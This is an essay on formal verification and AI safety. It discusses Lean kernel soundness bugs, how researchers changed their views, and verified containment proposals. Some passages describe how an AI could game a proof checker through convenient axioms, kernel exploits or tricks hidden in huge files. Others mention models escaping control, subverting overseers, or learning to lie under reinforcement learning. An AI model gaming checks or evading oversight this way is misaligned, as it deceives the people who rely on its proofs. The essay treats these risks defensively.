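In January 2026, before these bugs came to light, some proof engineers were already arguing that interactive theorem provers are not adversarially robust. The tools were developed among users who make mistakes but don't try to cheat. According to Lean's manual, Lean's ordinary check is meaningful only if the user trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an AI system is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work. If adding a convenient axiom, altering a definition or exploiting a kernel bug earns the same reward as a real proof, training will reinforce that behavior.

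The engineers gave an example of each kind of weakness. An AI might add an axiom that conflicts with what the user needs. It might use a feature that lets users vouch for unchecked code, such as one in ACL2 that can make a file appear to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Or it might find a soundness bug. The public issue tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of false statements. One critic replied that Lean's weaknesses reflected a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty, and that theorem provers were still much closer to being robust than other systems that could supply rewards. Lean's developers have since made rapid progress after they began treating the problem as urgent, which mostly supports the critic's view.

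So far there is more evidence that AI can cheat a checker than that it does so without being asked. Kumar's false disproof was part of the launch of his company, which uses a different, verified checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He works on Lean's kernels, so he would probably hear of public cases, but not necessarily of what happens during training at AI companies.

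Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on the question. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September 2026, Max predicts that within a year someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes them at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max reasons that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that companies have strong financial reasons to use Lean for training. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models were looking for all the bugs they found or stumbled on some while seeking rewards.

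Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. The suspicious definition in the Collatz file, for example, causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. A program that tampers with how Lean reads a file must call distinctive functions, which a simple text search can often find. An exported proof is also inert, so experts can examine it in many ways without running anything the AI wrote. Thomas worries most about size, because people audit short Lean files well, but an AI can hide a small trick among 100 million lines.

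### Checkers with proofs of their own

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a different lesson from the Collatz episode, arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple rules and derive recursive functions and data types from them, so a mistake in those derivations cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and several of their bugs arose there. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several errors that nanoda catches, though they were found by a deliberate search for bugs, not by routine rechecking. Paulson's point about small kernels still seems right. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified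 version of HOL Light, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel and have also built checkers that come with proofs. Breitner first tried to make a checker justify each of its steps in set theory, but this was too slow. His next checker, con-leche, needs only one general proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory and is therefore free of contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof does not slow the checker down. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

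Trusting con-leche is somewhat circular, since an AI wrote the proof that it is sound and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. A kernel bug could in principle have let a bad proof through, though rechecking the proof with unrelated kernels reduces this risk. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

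A faulty compiler could still make con-leche give wrong results. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug. Since October, a single Lean command has been able to recheck a project in a sandbox with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron.

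The present approach to external checking handled the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but larger developments may be a problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the approach will not cope with developments that large. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes paying bounties to people who find the remaining bugs. It also proposes listing soundness bugs in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, since other security software increasingly depends on these tools.

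### When the statement is false

An AI that can easily prove a true statement has little reason to cheat. It has more reason to cheat when the statement is false, for example because the program has the flaw that its specification forbids, and this is when safety depends most on the checker. To get a false proof past the full set of checks, an AI would now have to find compatible weaknesses in the official kernel and several others, two of which have soundness proofs, and exploit them through a file that cannot run code. That is far harder than exploiting two bugs in two kernels, as Kumar's proof did. A user who runs only the ordinary check gets much less protection.

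How quickly someone must act on a proof also matters. If a flaw in a mathematical proof takes a month to surface, mathematicians can recheck the exported file with a corrected kernel and withdraw the theorem. But a company that has connected a powerful AI system to the internet because of a proof about its sandbox may not be able to undo the damage if the proof is wrong. Max and Thomas's 48 hours would be a minor embarrassment for the mathematicians and possibly a disaster for the company.

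Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this basically an appeal to authority, because he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem holds, but someone who wants to confine an AI system only needs to know that it does. Lean is also an unusually good authority, because anyone can test it with independently written checkers.

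For a strong, deceptive prover, the statement would probably be an easier target than the kernels. Every checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem that is slightly weaker than readers believe, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers such attacks. The risk grows when AI also drafts the specification, as in the libsignal project. The argument that nobody needs to trust the prover is therefore fairly sound for the proof itself, provided that people use several up-to-date checkers. It fails if the prover also determines what the theorem means and nobody else reads the definitions.

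## How have formal-methods researchers changed their minds?

Most of the evidence comes from individuals who have publicly explained why they changed their minds. The closest thing to a measurement is RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, published in June 2026. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked formal-methods experts, reportedly 23 of them, how important and tractable it is to use formal methods for AI safety.

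With so few people, even a clear majority is hard to interpret. If 14 of 23 randomly sampled experts agreed with a statement, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The actual sample was probably not random, because experts who consider the subject hopeless have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The survey also covers only one point in time. Nobody seems to have asked formal-methods researchers the same questions before and after AI could write long proofs. O'Brien and colleagues collected ratings in early 2025, but from a different group of people and on a different list of topics, so any difference from RAND's results could reflect who answered. Garavel and colleagues (2020) surveyed well-known scientists about the past, present and future of formal methods. Their survey gives some idea of what worried the field before language models could write proofs,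 including whether its knowledge would reach the next generation, but it can't serve as a baseline for RAND's questions.

### Why Donaldson left and came back

Donaldson, the computer scientist who described the four problems of scale, has changed his mind twice. In 2011 he and his colleagues started GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs for graphics processors have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first.

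Thousands of threads may run at once, but every race involves exactly two. GPUVerify therefore examined an arbitrary pair of threads and made only loose assumptions about what the others might have left in memory. This kept the problem small, but it caused false alarms when a thread's behaviour depended on data that other threads had written. The tool also needed loop invariants. It generated many candidates from patterns common in real programs and discarded those it could not prove. If the remaining invariants were not enough, the user received a warning that looked just like a report of a real bug. Switching to another logical solver, or sometimes even simplifying the program, could make a fast proof slow. Donaldson concluded that this unpredictability had limited GPUVerify more than program size had.

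When Donaldson gave talks about the tool, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler that translated the verified program. A friend suggested testing compilers with random programs. One of his students built a fuzzer that did this, and it found more than 50 bugs. A later tool, GraphicsFuzz, rewrote graphics programs in ways that should not change the picture and looked for pictures that changed anyway. One bug it exposed let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. From around 2014 Donaldson moved steadily towards this kind of work, because developers quickly confirmed and fixed what he found. Google bought his company in 2018.

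He attributes his return to the models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5. He had never used Lean, but with the model's help he quickly proved a sizeable theorem about which sets of data a random generator can produce. He has since joined Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves language models to users. His reasons for leaving and returning are closely related. GPUVerify depended on invariants that nobody could reasonably ask programmers to write. Language models are good at proposing such invariants, and a checker rejects the bad ones.

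Donaldson does not think AI has solved all four problems of scale. He expects it to help most with writing proofs, and also to make tools easier to build and teams easier to organize. If it can repair proofs after each change to a program, he thinks one of the main arguments from 1979 will be much weaker. He is less sure about automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model cannot shrink a system's state space. An agent could keep adjusting a solver's settings until a broken proof worked again, but the underlying search would be as hard as before. He may be slightly too cautious here, since the invariants in Claude's fuzz-test proofs made such a search unnecessary.

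Donaldson acknowledges that finding proofs is also intractable in the worst case. He suspects that AI succeeds at it because writing a proof is more like programming than solving the hardest puzzles theorists can construct. This seems plausible, since people usually write a program with some idea of why it works, and the proof can follow that idea.

He is less optimistic about human expertise, and expects fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. People often get lost for a while when learning a difficult formalism, and someone who can ask a model for help at every obstacle may never understand it deeply. Having fewer experts could be a problem even if AI writes the proofs, because a checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, and finding one in thousands of lines of definitions may take deep expertise.

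### Jane Street after 25 years

Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods. It is now hiring a team to work on them. Minsky doesn't quite say that the earlier judgment was wrong. The firm already relied on type systems, which he regards as lightweight formal methods, and made exceptions for a few special cases such as hardware. But he thought full proofs cost too much for ordinary software, even the firm's most critical programs, and gave seL4 as an example.

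AI agents changed Minsky's assessment of whether proofs are worth the effort. They made proofs easier to produce and allowed more programmers to attempt them. They also made proofs more useful, because agents write a great deal of code that people have to review. In Minsky's experience, this code often achieves the immediate goal but is too complicated, mishandles unusual cases and ignores rules that the rest of the program depends on. Proofs could replace some of this review.

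The other benefit Minsky sees is feedback for coding agents. Jane Street uses OxCaml, its extended version of the programming language OCaml, whose type system can rule out data races. When an agent writes code that might contain a data race, the compiler rejects it and the agent tries again. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of testing, this guarantee covers every case. He has already seen agents benefit from such guarantees, and he hopes proofs will extend them to properties that types can't easily express.

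Jane Street's spending is better evidence than a prediction, because the company is using its own money and does not sell verification. It also controls its own programming language and employs programmers who complain when new type-system features arrive late, so other companies may find the change harder. Minsky reports that models still need help with complex proofs. A programmer may know why her code works but not how to explain it to a proof assistant, and the model mainly helps with the explanation.

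Mike Dodds, a verification specialist at the company Galois, had reached a similar view in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. His surprise at how many proof steps Claude Code could complete was a change of mind about AI, since he had not abandoned formal methods. His "sometimes" and Minsky's caveat may already be becoming outdated, because Google DeepMind's agents later searched for their libsignal proofs without supervision.

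In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected habit to be a bigger obstacle than technology. Progress in the year since then has supported his view of the technology, but it is much less clear whether verification has become mainstream. The most impressive results have come from AI companies and verification specialists, and most programmers still ship code without proofs.

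De Moura changed direction well before any of them, for a reason unrelated to language models. He had created Z3, a solver that helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects. But according to Lean FRO, its proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, since a minor edit to the code could break them. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide step by step. This approach also happens to suit language models, which can read the current goals and propose the next step much as a person does. Even so, the verified compression library lean-zip came sooner than he had expected.

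### Who announces a change of mind

People who have changed their minds are more likely to write about it than people who haven't, and several of these writers also have something to gain. De Moura leads the development of Lean. Minsky's post ends by inviting applications to his new team. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds Keystone, and according to Ammann's thesis, the programme aims to expand formal verification with AI. Donaldson notes that its call for proposals closely matches his own argument. He says the successful Lean proof came first and inspired the project, so the grant probably didn't cause his change of mind, though it helps explain why he is now giving talks about that change.

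RAND also funds this kind of work, so it has some reason to hope that the experts it surveys will find it promising. Its centre for AI security conceived and funded a project in which Galois would use AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, inside the Linux kernel. Galois reasonably described the project as a useful test whether or not it succeeded, since a failure would show where the tools fall short.

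Many senior figures in formal methods reportedly remain sceptical of AI, though nobody has counted them. A sceptic may doubt that AI can write good proofs, or may accept that it can but object to AI for other reasons. Supporters also disagree with one another. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that philanthropists should fund much more verification, but calls it foolish to pay for AI to replace popular open-source programs wholesale with verified versions. Much of what those programs are supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, which an AI agent may never see.

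### DeMillo and Lipton are unmoved

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton wrote the 1979 attack on program verification with a third author. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the same argument to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They reason that producing an argument now takes almost no effort, but human attention is as scarce as ever. They organize their case around specification, regress and utility. They mention software only in passing and don't discuss AI safety, so it isn't obvious which of their arguments apply to AI safety.

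DeMillo and Lipton's argument about specification begins with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But if the cube has a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside, all the numbers double, giving 4. For a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler could not exclude such cases in 1750 because nobody had the necessary concepts, and mathematicians took about a hundred more years to find a good definition. They conclude that an AI can easily misread a conjecture while formalizing it and then flawlessly prove the wrong thing.

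This can happen, and the Lean code for some of OpenAI's October papers did not state the main theorem. But Euler's formula also shows an advantage of formal proof. If someone had given Lean a definition of a solid that allowed cavities, the formula would have been false and the proof would have failed, which might have exposed the problem much sooner than a century of debate did. The danger is a definition that is too narrow, such as one that counts only cubes as solids, because the proof then succeeds and only a reader can notice that the theorem is too weak.

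They go further and predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because people will never stop refining the definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are clear counterexamples. Lean had accepted a proof of the first by September, and it accepted a proof of the second in the month their paper appeared. Experts had already examined the definitions used in both statements. The prediction may still hold for subjects whose definitions are disputed, and the definition of "harm" is less settled than that of the zeros of the zeta function.

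*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a more careful version of the point. Suppose a mathematician wants a computer to check that a formal statement S faithfully expresses her informal question Q. A computer can compare S only with another formal object, so she has to write Q formally, as S′. She then needs to know whether S′ faithfully expresses Q. However many times she repeats this, she eventually has to judge without mechanical help that some formal statement means what she intended. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about programs, based on the gap between a formal description and the behaviour of a physical machine.

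Better AI provers cannot remove this last human judgment, but testing requires it too, because whoever writes a test must decide what the correct output is. That decision is often easier, since people can usually recognize the right answer for one input more reliably than a correct statement about all inputs. Donaldson therefore recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. For the sorting specification that didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a tester could try the input 3, 1, 2 and see that the specification accepts an empty list as output.

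DeMillo and Lipton's second argument, about regress, is that automation has hidden the need for trust without reducing it. To accept a proof in Lean, they write, a mathematician must trust the language model that found it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on trusting software, which showed that someone can alter a compiler so that it adds a back door to other programs and copies the alteration into every new copy of itself. Reading the source code, however carefully, would then not reveal the change.

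They are wrong to put the language model on this list, since a working kernel rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. They have a stronger case for including the kernel, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 makes it hard to defend the claim they quote from Lean's website, that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". However, they attribute the failure of the second checker, nanoda, to blind spots it shared with Lean, whereas de Moura's postmortem traces the failure to a separate bug. Lean users can also now recheck a proof with programs written in several languages and built with different compilers, which makes Thompson's attack harder.

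DeMillo and Lipton also fear that a single false lemma could enter a shared library and undermine every result built on it. The risk is real, particularly with provers that search for such weaknesses. But Lean records which results each proof uses, so once someone finds the false lemma, a computer can list every theorem that depends on it. When a published paper turns out to be wrong, mathematicians have to find the affected results largely by hand.

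The public response to the Collatz disproof was a social process of the kind they value. Gopinathan, de Moura and Paulson all scrutinized the checker, which many thousands of proofs share, so nobody had to scrutinize each proof separately. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) similarly argues that the 1979 thesis was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. It argues that by 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel's results and had moved on to asking whether the formal statement was the right one.

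DeMillo and Lipton's third argument applies even if the specification is perfect and the checker has no faults. They ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it, since it then conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. Mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can use elsewhere, and even a mistaken proof is sometimes valuable because refuting it leads to new ideas. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts.

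This is a strong argument about mathematics, and it has a long history. In the 1990s William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. The argument is much weaker for software. Someone who sends private messages on her phone needs little more than a reliable yes or no on whether anyone else can read them. The engineers who maintain the program need more, because they have to change it without breaking the proof. If AI can repair the proof for them, they may not need to understand it in detail, but they still need to understand what it guarantees.

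The mathematicians' complaint about attention also applies to software in one respect. Most of the 418 bug reports from the CPython project were minor, but somebody still has to read them. If AI produces such reports for thousands of projects, many run by volunteers, the maintainers may face the same problem as the mathematicians with 722 papers.

The 1979 paper also suggested that almost no theorem would ever receive a complete formal proof. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) quotes that passage and responds with case studies in which papers could include machine-checked proofs with reasonable effort. He published them in May 2025, several months before the release of the models that changed Donaldson's mind.

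### Scaling proofs and proving AI safe

Nearly all of these changes of mind concern whether formal methods will scale, meaning whether it will be practical to prove things people already know how to state. Proving an AI system safe also requires stating what safe behaviour is, and usually requires an accurate world model. Minsky is interested in the code his firm runs, and Kleppmann's prediction was about ordinary software. Donaldson chose to verify the software that serves models partly because its specification is unusually clean, and his proofs would not cover whether a model's answers are harmful. A researcher could agree with all three and still accept every objection Dickson raised about the physical world.

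The two claims do overlap where safety depends on conventional software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, discusses using AI provers to harden critical infrastructure and compares this with Everest, a project that spent years verifying the software behind secure web connections. The post concedes that such work is not specific to AI safety, because almost everyone benefits from secure infrastructure. But superintelligent AI could justify far more of this work than ordinary threats would. If engineers had already secured the power grid more thoroughly than the threat from human attackers warranted, a model that had copied itself out of its developer's control might find it harder to take over.

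Another LessWrong post, *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, goes further, arguing that verification may be the most potent protection against misbehaviour by superintelligent systems because nobody could foresee such a system's plans and a proof doesn't require anyone to. A proof that no program in a sandbox can change a certain file covers every attack within the proof's assumptions, including attacks that no person would think of. Even this post makes the protection conditional on people managing to write down what they need, and making proofs easier to produce does little to help them do that.

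Some formal-methods researchers do want to make formal claims about the models themselves. In June 2026, a keynote at PLDI, a major programming-languages conference, presented methods for certifying properties of chatbots and agents, including the risk of catastrophic conversations. According to the abstract, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), these methods provide guarantees that generalize better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Meeting that standard is easier than proving something about every possible conversation. The speaker also said the talk challenged a common assumption that formal methods are too rigid and unscalable for frontier AI, which suggests that many researchers still believed this several months after the models that led Donaldson to return came out.

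## How have machine-learning and AI safety researchers changed their minds?

Formal-methods researchers mostly changed their minds about whether anyone could produce enough proofs. Machine-learning and AI safety researchers have changed their minds at least as much about what the proofs should cover. Some of the best-known supporters of proof-based AI safety now expect AI to write far more proofs than they expected in 2024, but they want to use those proofs for more modest goals.

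### A student's case for theory

Theoretical alignment is the mathematical study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It tends to progress slowly, so safety researchers often thought it promising only if advanced AI was a long way off. In early 2025 an undergraduate argued against this view in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a LessWrong post. The student expected AI to improve unusually fast at formally verified mathematics because a proof checker provides a clean training signal. In the student's view, there would be a period when researchers could get proofs on request even though AI was still poor at planning long projects, and progress would then depend on people's skill at posing questions.

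The student thought the field had two or three months to prepare. In the student's view, researchers should agree on formal definitions of what they study, and each should write down 100 to 1,000 questions so that nobody would waste a week deciding what to ask a successor to AlphaProof. The student also thought they should accept only formal proofs, because when most models of the time could not complete a proof, their output hid or played down its flaws.

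In the comments on *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, one reader agreed with the general direction but thought the period could easily last several years. Another asked to see the question bank, which did not exist because the language for asking the questions did not exist either. The student had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalized most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity. Defining them soon became too big a project for one person, and the winter break had ended.

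The forecast got the direction of progress right, but general models became good at Lean only towards the end of 2025, which was not when it had predicted. The period of strong proving and weak planning was also less distinct than the student expected. By August 2026, Claude agents could plan the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem largely by themselves. The advice about definitions has held up better, because although AI can now draft the missing definitions, researchers still have to agree that they are the right ones.

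### Irving's forecasts

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In June 2026 he forecast what people and AI would prove by the end of 2027, giving a probability above 80% to each of three results: proofs that clang and gcc, the two leading C compilers, are correct; a proof that Linux is memory-safe; and a proof covering one whole commercial chip.

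All of these are enormous by past standards. Linux has roughly 40 million lines of code, about 4,600 times as many as seL4. Memory safety is a weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved, but Linux almost certainly still contains memory errors, and code that contains them can't be proved memory-safe. Someone would have to find and fix every error in the code the proof covers. The maintainers would also have to accept the fixes, or the theorem would apply only to a private copy that nobody else runs.

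If each forecast had an 80% probability, the chance of all three coming true could be from 40% to 80%, depending on how closely they are linked. It would be 51% if they were independent. The upper part of the range seems more likely, because an AI that could verify gcc would probably help a lot with verifying Linux.

No proof of any of the three seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but other results have made the forecasts more plausible. In October, Anthropic and Theorem published Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, and Google DeepMind's proofs about libsignal followed in November. The October proofs did not cover programs that share data between threads, as Linux constantly does. gcc presents a different difficulty because its developers, unlike CompCert's, did not design it to be verified.

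Irving added that these proofs would give only partial confidence if AI wrote part of the specifications. This probably matters least for Linux, because memory safety is a familiar property that people can state fairly briefly. It matters more for compilers, because specifying a correct compiler requires defining what every C program means and what every processor instruction does. If an AI drafts those definitions and misreads a rule, a compiler with the same error will pass verification.

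Late that month, Irving gave an interview to Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about the effects of advanced AI. He expected AI far more capable than people within two to three years, though he said it could take 10 to 20. AI companies plan to control such systems by training them to have good character, having AI systems help supervise one another, and monitoring them closely. Irving thinks this could work. He also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways.

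He is wary of assuming that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, partly because of an experience at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

Irving has since cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that will study alignment with mathematical models and small experiments. He thinks AI could automate an unusually large share of theoretical work, because it can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. The student made a similar argument in early 2025, but Irving is hiring people to act on it.

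He does not necessarily aim for a complete proof that an AI is safe. A useful result might show that one family of training algorithms works and that another fails when it meets a particular obstacle. A company could then abandon the second family before training a dangerous model with it. A proof that some approach cannot work might also help persuade governments to slow AI development.

Irving's earlier work on debate is an example of what such theorems cover. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Lean could check a theorem like this, but the theorem describes ideal debaters. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a trained network argues that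 well or that honestly.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

Safety researchers call methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided, such as debate, "scalable oversight". *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, April 2026) proposed proof assistants as another such method. Miranda, who works on machine learning at Stanford, was responding to colleagues who worried that AI tools made researchers feel more productive without improving their research. Models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it. One colleague had noticed students who were sure they had discovered something but could not explain why.

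Miranda answered that checking does not require one person to read everything. With Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, Lean can check the long proof, and a person only has to check the short statement. He warned that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Most other forms of scalable oversight use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and nobody has verified that the supervisors are trustworthy. A proof checker has faults but no goals, and experts can examine it once and then use it for millions of proofs. This is probably the best argument for Miranda's proposal. He also thought the proposal was becoming more urgent. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Miranda wrote that he did not understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He concluded that informal review by experts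 would not keep up. Mathematicians faced this problem that October, when OpenAI published 722 papers.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a very favourable example, however. The specifications and processor descriptions behind the libsignal proofs are the length of a long book. Much of what people want to oversee, such as whether a model's advice to a patient was sensible, has no formal statement. Miranda, who is bolder than most on this point, sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently rich language could not formally describe feelings, values and even love. Even if he is right, a supervisor would need an actual description that other people accept.

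Miranda is less convincing about the limits of proof. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and Miranda suggests that this might not matter if physical reality is continuous. But a proof in Lean is a finite string of symbols whether or not reality is continuous, so Gödel's result still applies to Lean. In practice, it rarely prevents people from verifying software.

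### What two research agendas recommend

Individual enthusiasts might not be representative of the field. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) used interviews and a workshop to ask more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society where progress would do most for AI security. In their answers, formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance, while a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first. Verification was not among the ten areas they considered most cost-effective.

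In the early 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, ratings were also higher for importance than for tractability. But ninth place in the new agenda and 54th place in that survey are not comparable, because the two groups ranked different lists. The new agenda is also not fully independent of RAND's survey of formal-methods experts, since Steratore worked on both. Another co-author, Everett Smith, cofounded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The agenda discloses that its recommendations on agents, including the one on verification, could expand the company's market.

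Its co-authors also include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to subvert the people in charge. The chapter on verification also assumes that models might try to do this. AI agents may become too numerous and fast for people to watch, and they may look for weaknesses in the computers they run on. Proofs could remove whole classes of these weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents may now make such proofs practical for much more of the infrastructure.

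Gekker and colleagues suggest building a verified limit on how much data an agent can send out of a data centre. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, and a proof establishes that no more than one gigabyte can leave the data centre each day, copying all the weights out over the network would take at least 1,000 days. The limit would not stop an agent from sending a harmful message of a few kilobytes. They also suggest verified logs that an agent cannot alter, and tools that prove a program rewritten by an AI behaves like the original.

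Some of this may be easier inside an AI company than elsewhere. A cloud provider has to keep its customers' data private, but a company running its own agents can inspect all their traffic, which makes simpler designs possible. The agenda also recommends against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because agents trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots. It describes human review, hardware restrictions and formal verification as more independent safeguards.

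*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second document from July, had a broader scope and over 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) among the lead writers. Its steering committee includes Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI. The document recommends research on proofs about code that AI writes, about the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools, and about the measures that contain the model. The aim is the kind of assurance that engineers expect for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

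Casper and Mindermann say bluntly that, when applied to the model itself, these techniques cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave, at least with current models and methods. They cite the 2024 framework as a possible future route to such assurance. A consensus document tends to avoid statements that influential contributors reject, so three researchers who co-wrote the framework presumably found this assessment of current techniques acceptable. Bengio and his colleagues never said that the framework was ready to use, so accepting the assessment need not mean that they have changed their minds.

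### How ARIA's programme changed direction

ARIA, the British research agency, has changed its plans twice because of what it learned about AI and politics. When its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA intended this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would block any action it could not show to be safe.

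Part of the budget was for training specialized AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, David Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled this part. The previous four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he thought new models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund anyway. He was already likely to reject every team that applied, and when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he quickly agreed. The programme moved £18 million of its £59 million from machine learning to the tools. The decision looks right in hindsight, since general models from AI companies produced many of the following year's largest proofs.

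Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026, explains the other change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. One precedent was HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams. The attacks were on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. People wrote those proofs by hand, and Ammann wants to find out how much further AI can take the approach.

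When Dalrymple cancelled the training work, his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many now send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The programme's call for proposals, listed by Innovate UK Business Connect, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build and verify secure systems, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them. Funding attackers is sensible because they can exploit whatever the defenders' world model leaves out, and proof assistants don't detect such omissions.

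Dalrymple's views have changed more than the programme has. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that Safeguarded AI never aimed to prove that an AI is safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a containment vessel around it. The AI works inside a verified container and produces software, perhaps with some small, single-purpose neural networks. Only products with a checked proof leave the container.

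In 2022 he predicted that this would take five to ten years, while at least one prominent critic said 30 to 60. He still thinks it is technically feasible, but he now believes it would already have to be ready to prevent the release of dangerous AI. He also no longer expects governments to make everyone use it, because he thinks a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on foreign chip-making machines has made an agreement to slow down unattractive for both sides. He now hopes that the many well-behaved AI systems will use formal tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against the dangerous ones.

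Dalrymple has also become much less worried. In 2022 he put the chance of catastrophe above 70%, and he now puts it below 5%, mainly because recent models answer his philosophical questions wisely. He admits he cannot pass this evidence on to anyone else. So one of the main proponents of proof-based AI safety came to rely less on proofs while AI was getting much better at writing them, and his reasons had little to do with proofs.

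His advice on training has also changed. In 2025 he recommended proof checkers to AI companies as a source of rewards that would be hard for models to cheat. By July 2026 he was urging them not to use reinforcement learning with automatically verified rewards, which he blames for teaching an earlier OpenAI model to lie. His later advice makes no exception for proof checkers, although the two positions are compatible if the problem is only with verifiers that a model can fool. Training of this kind also helped to produce the provers that his former programme relies on.

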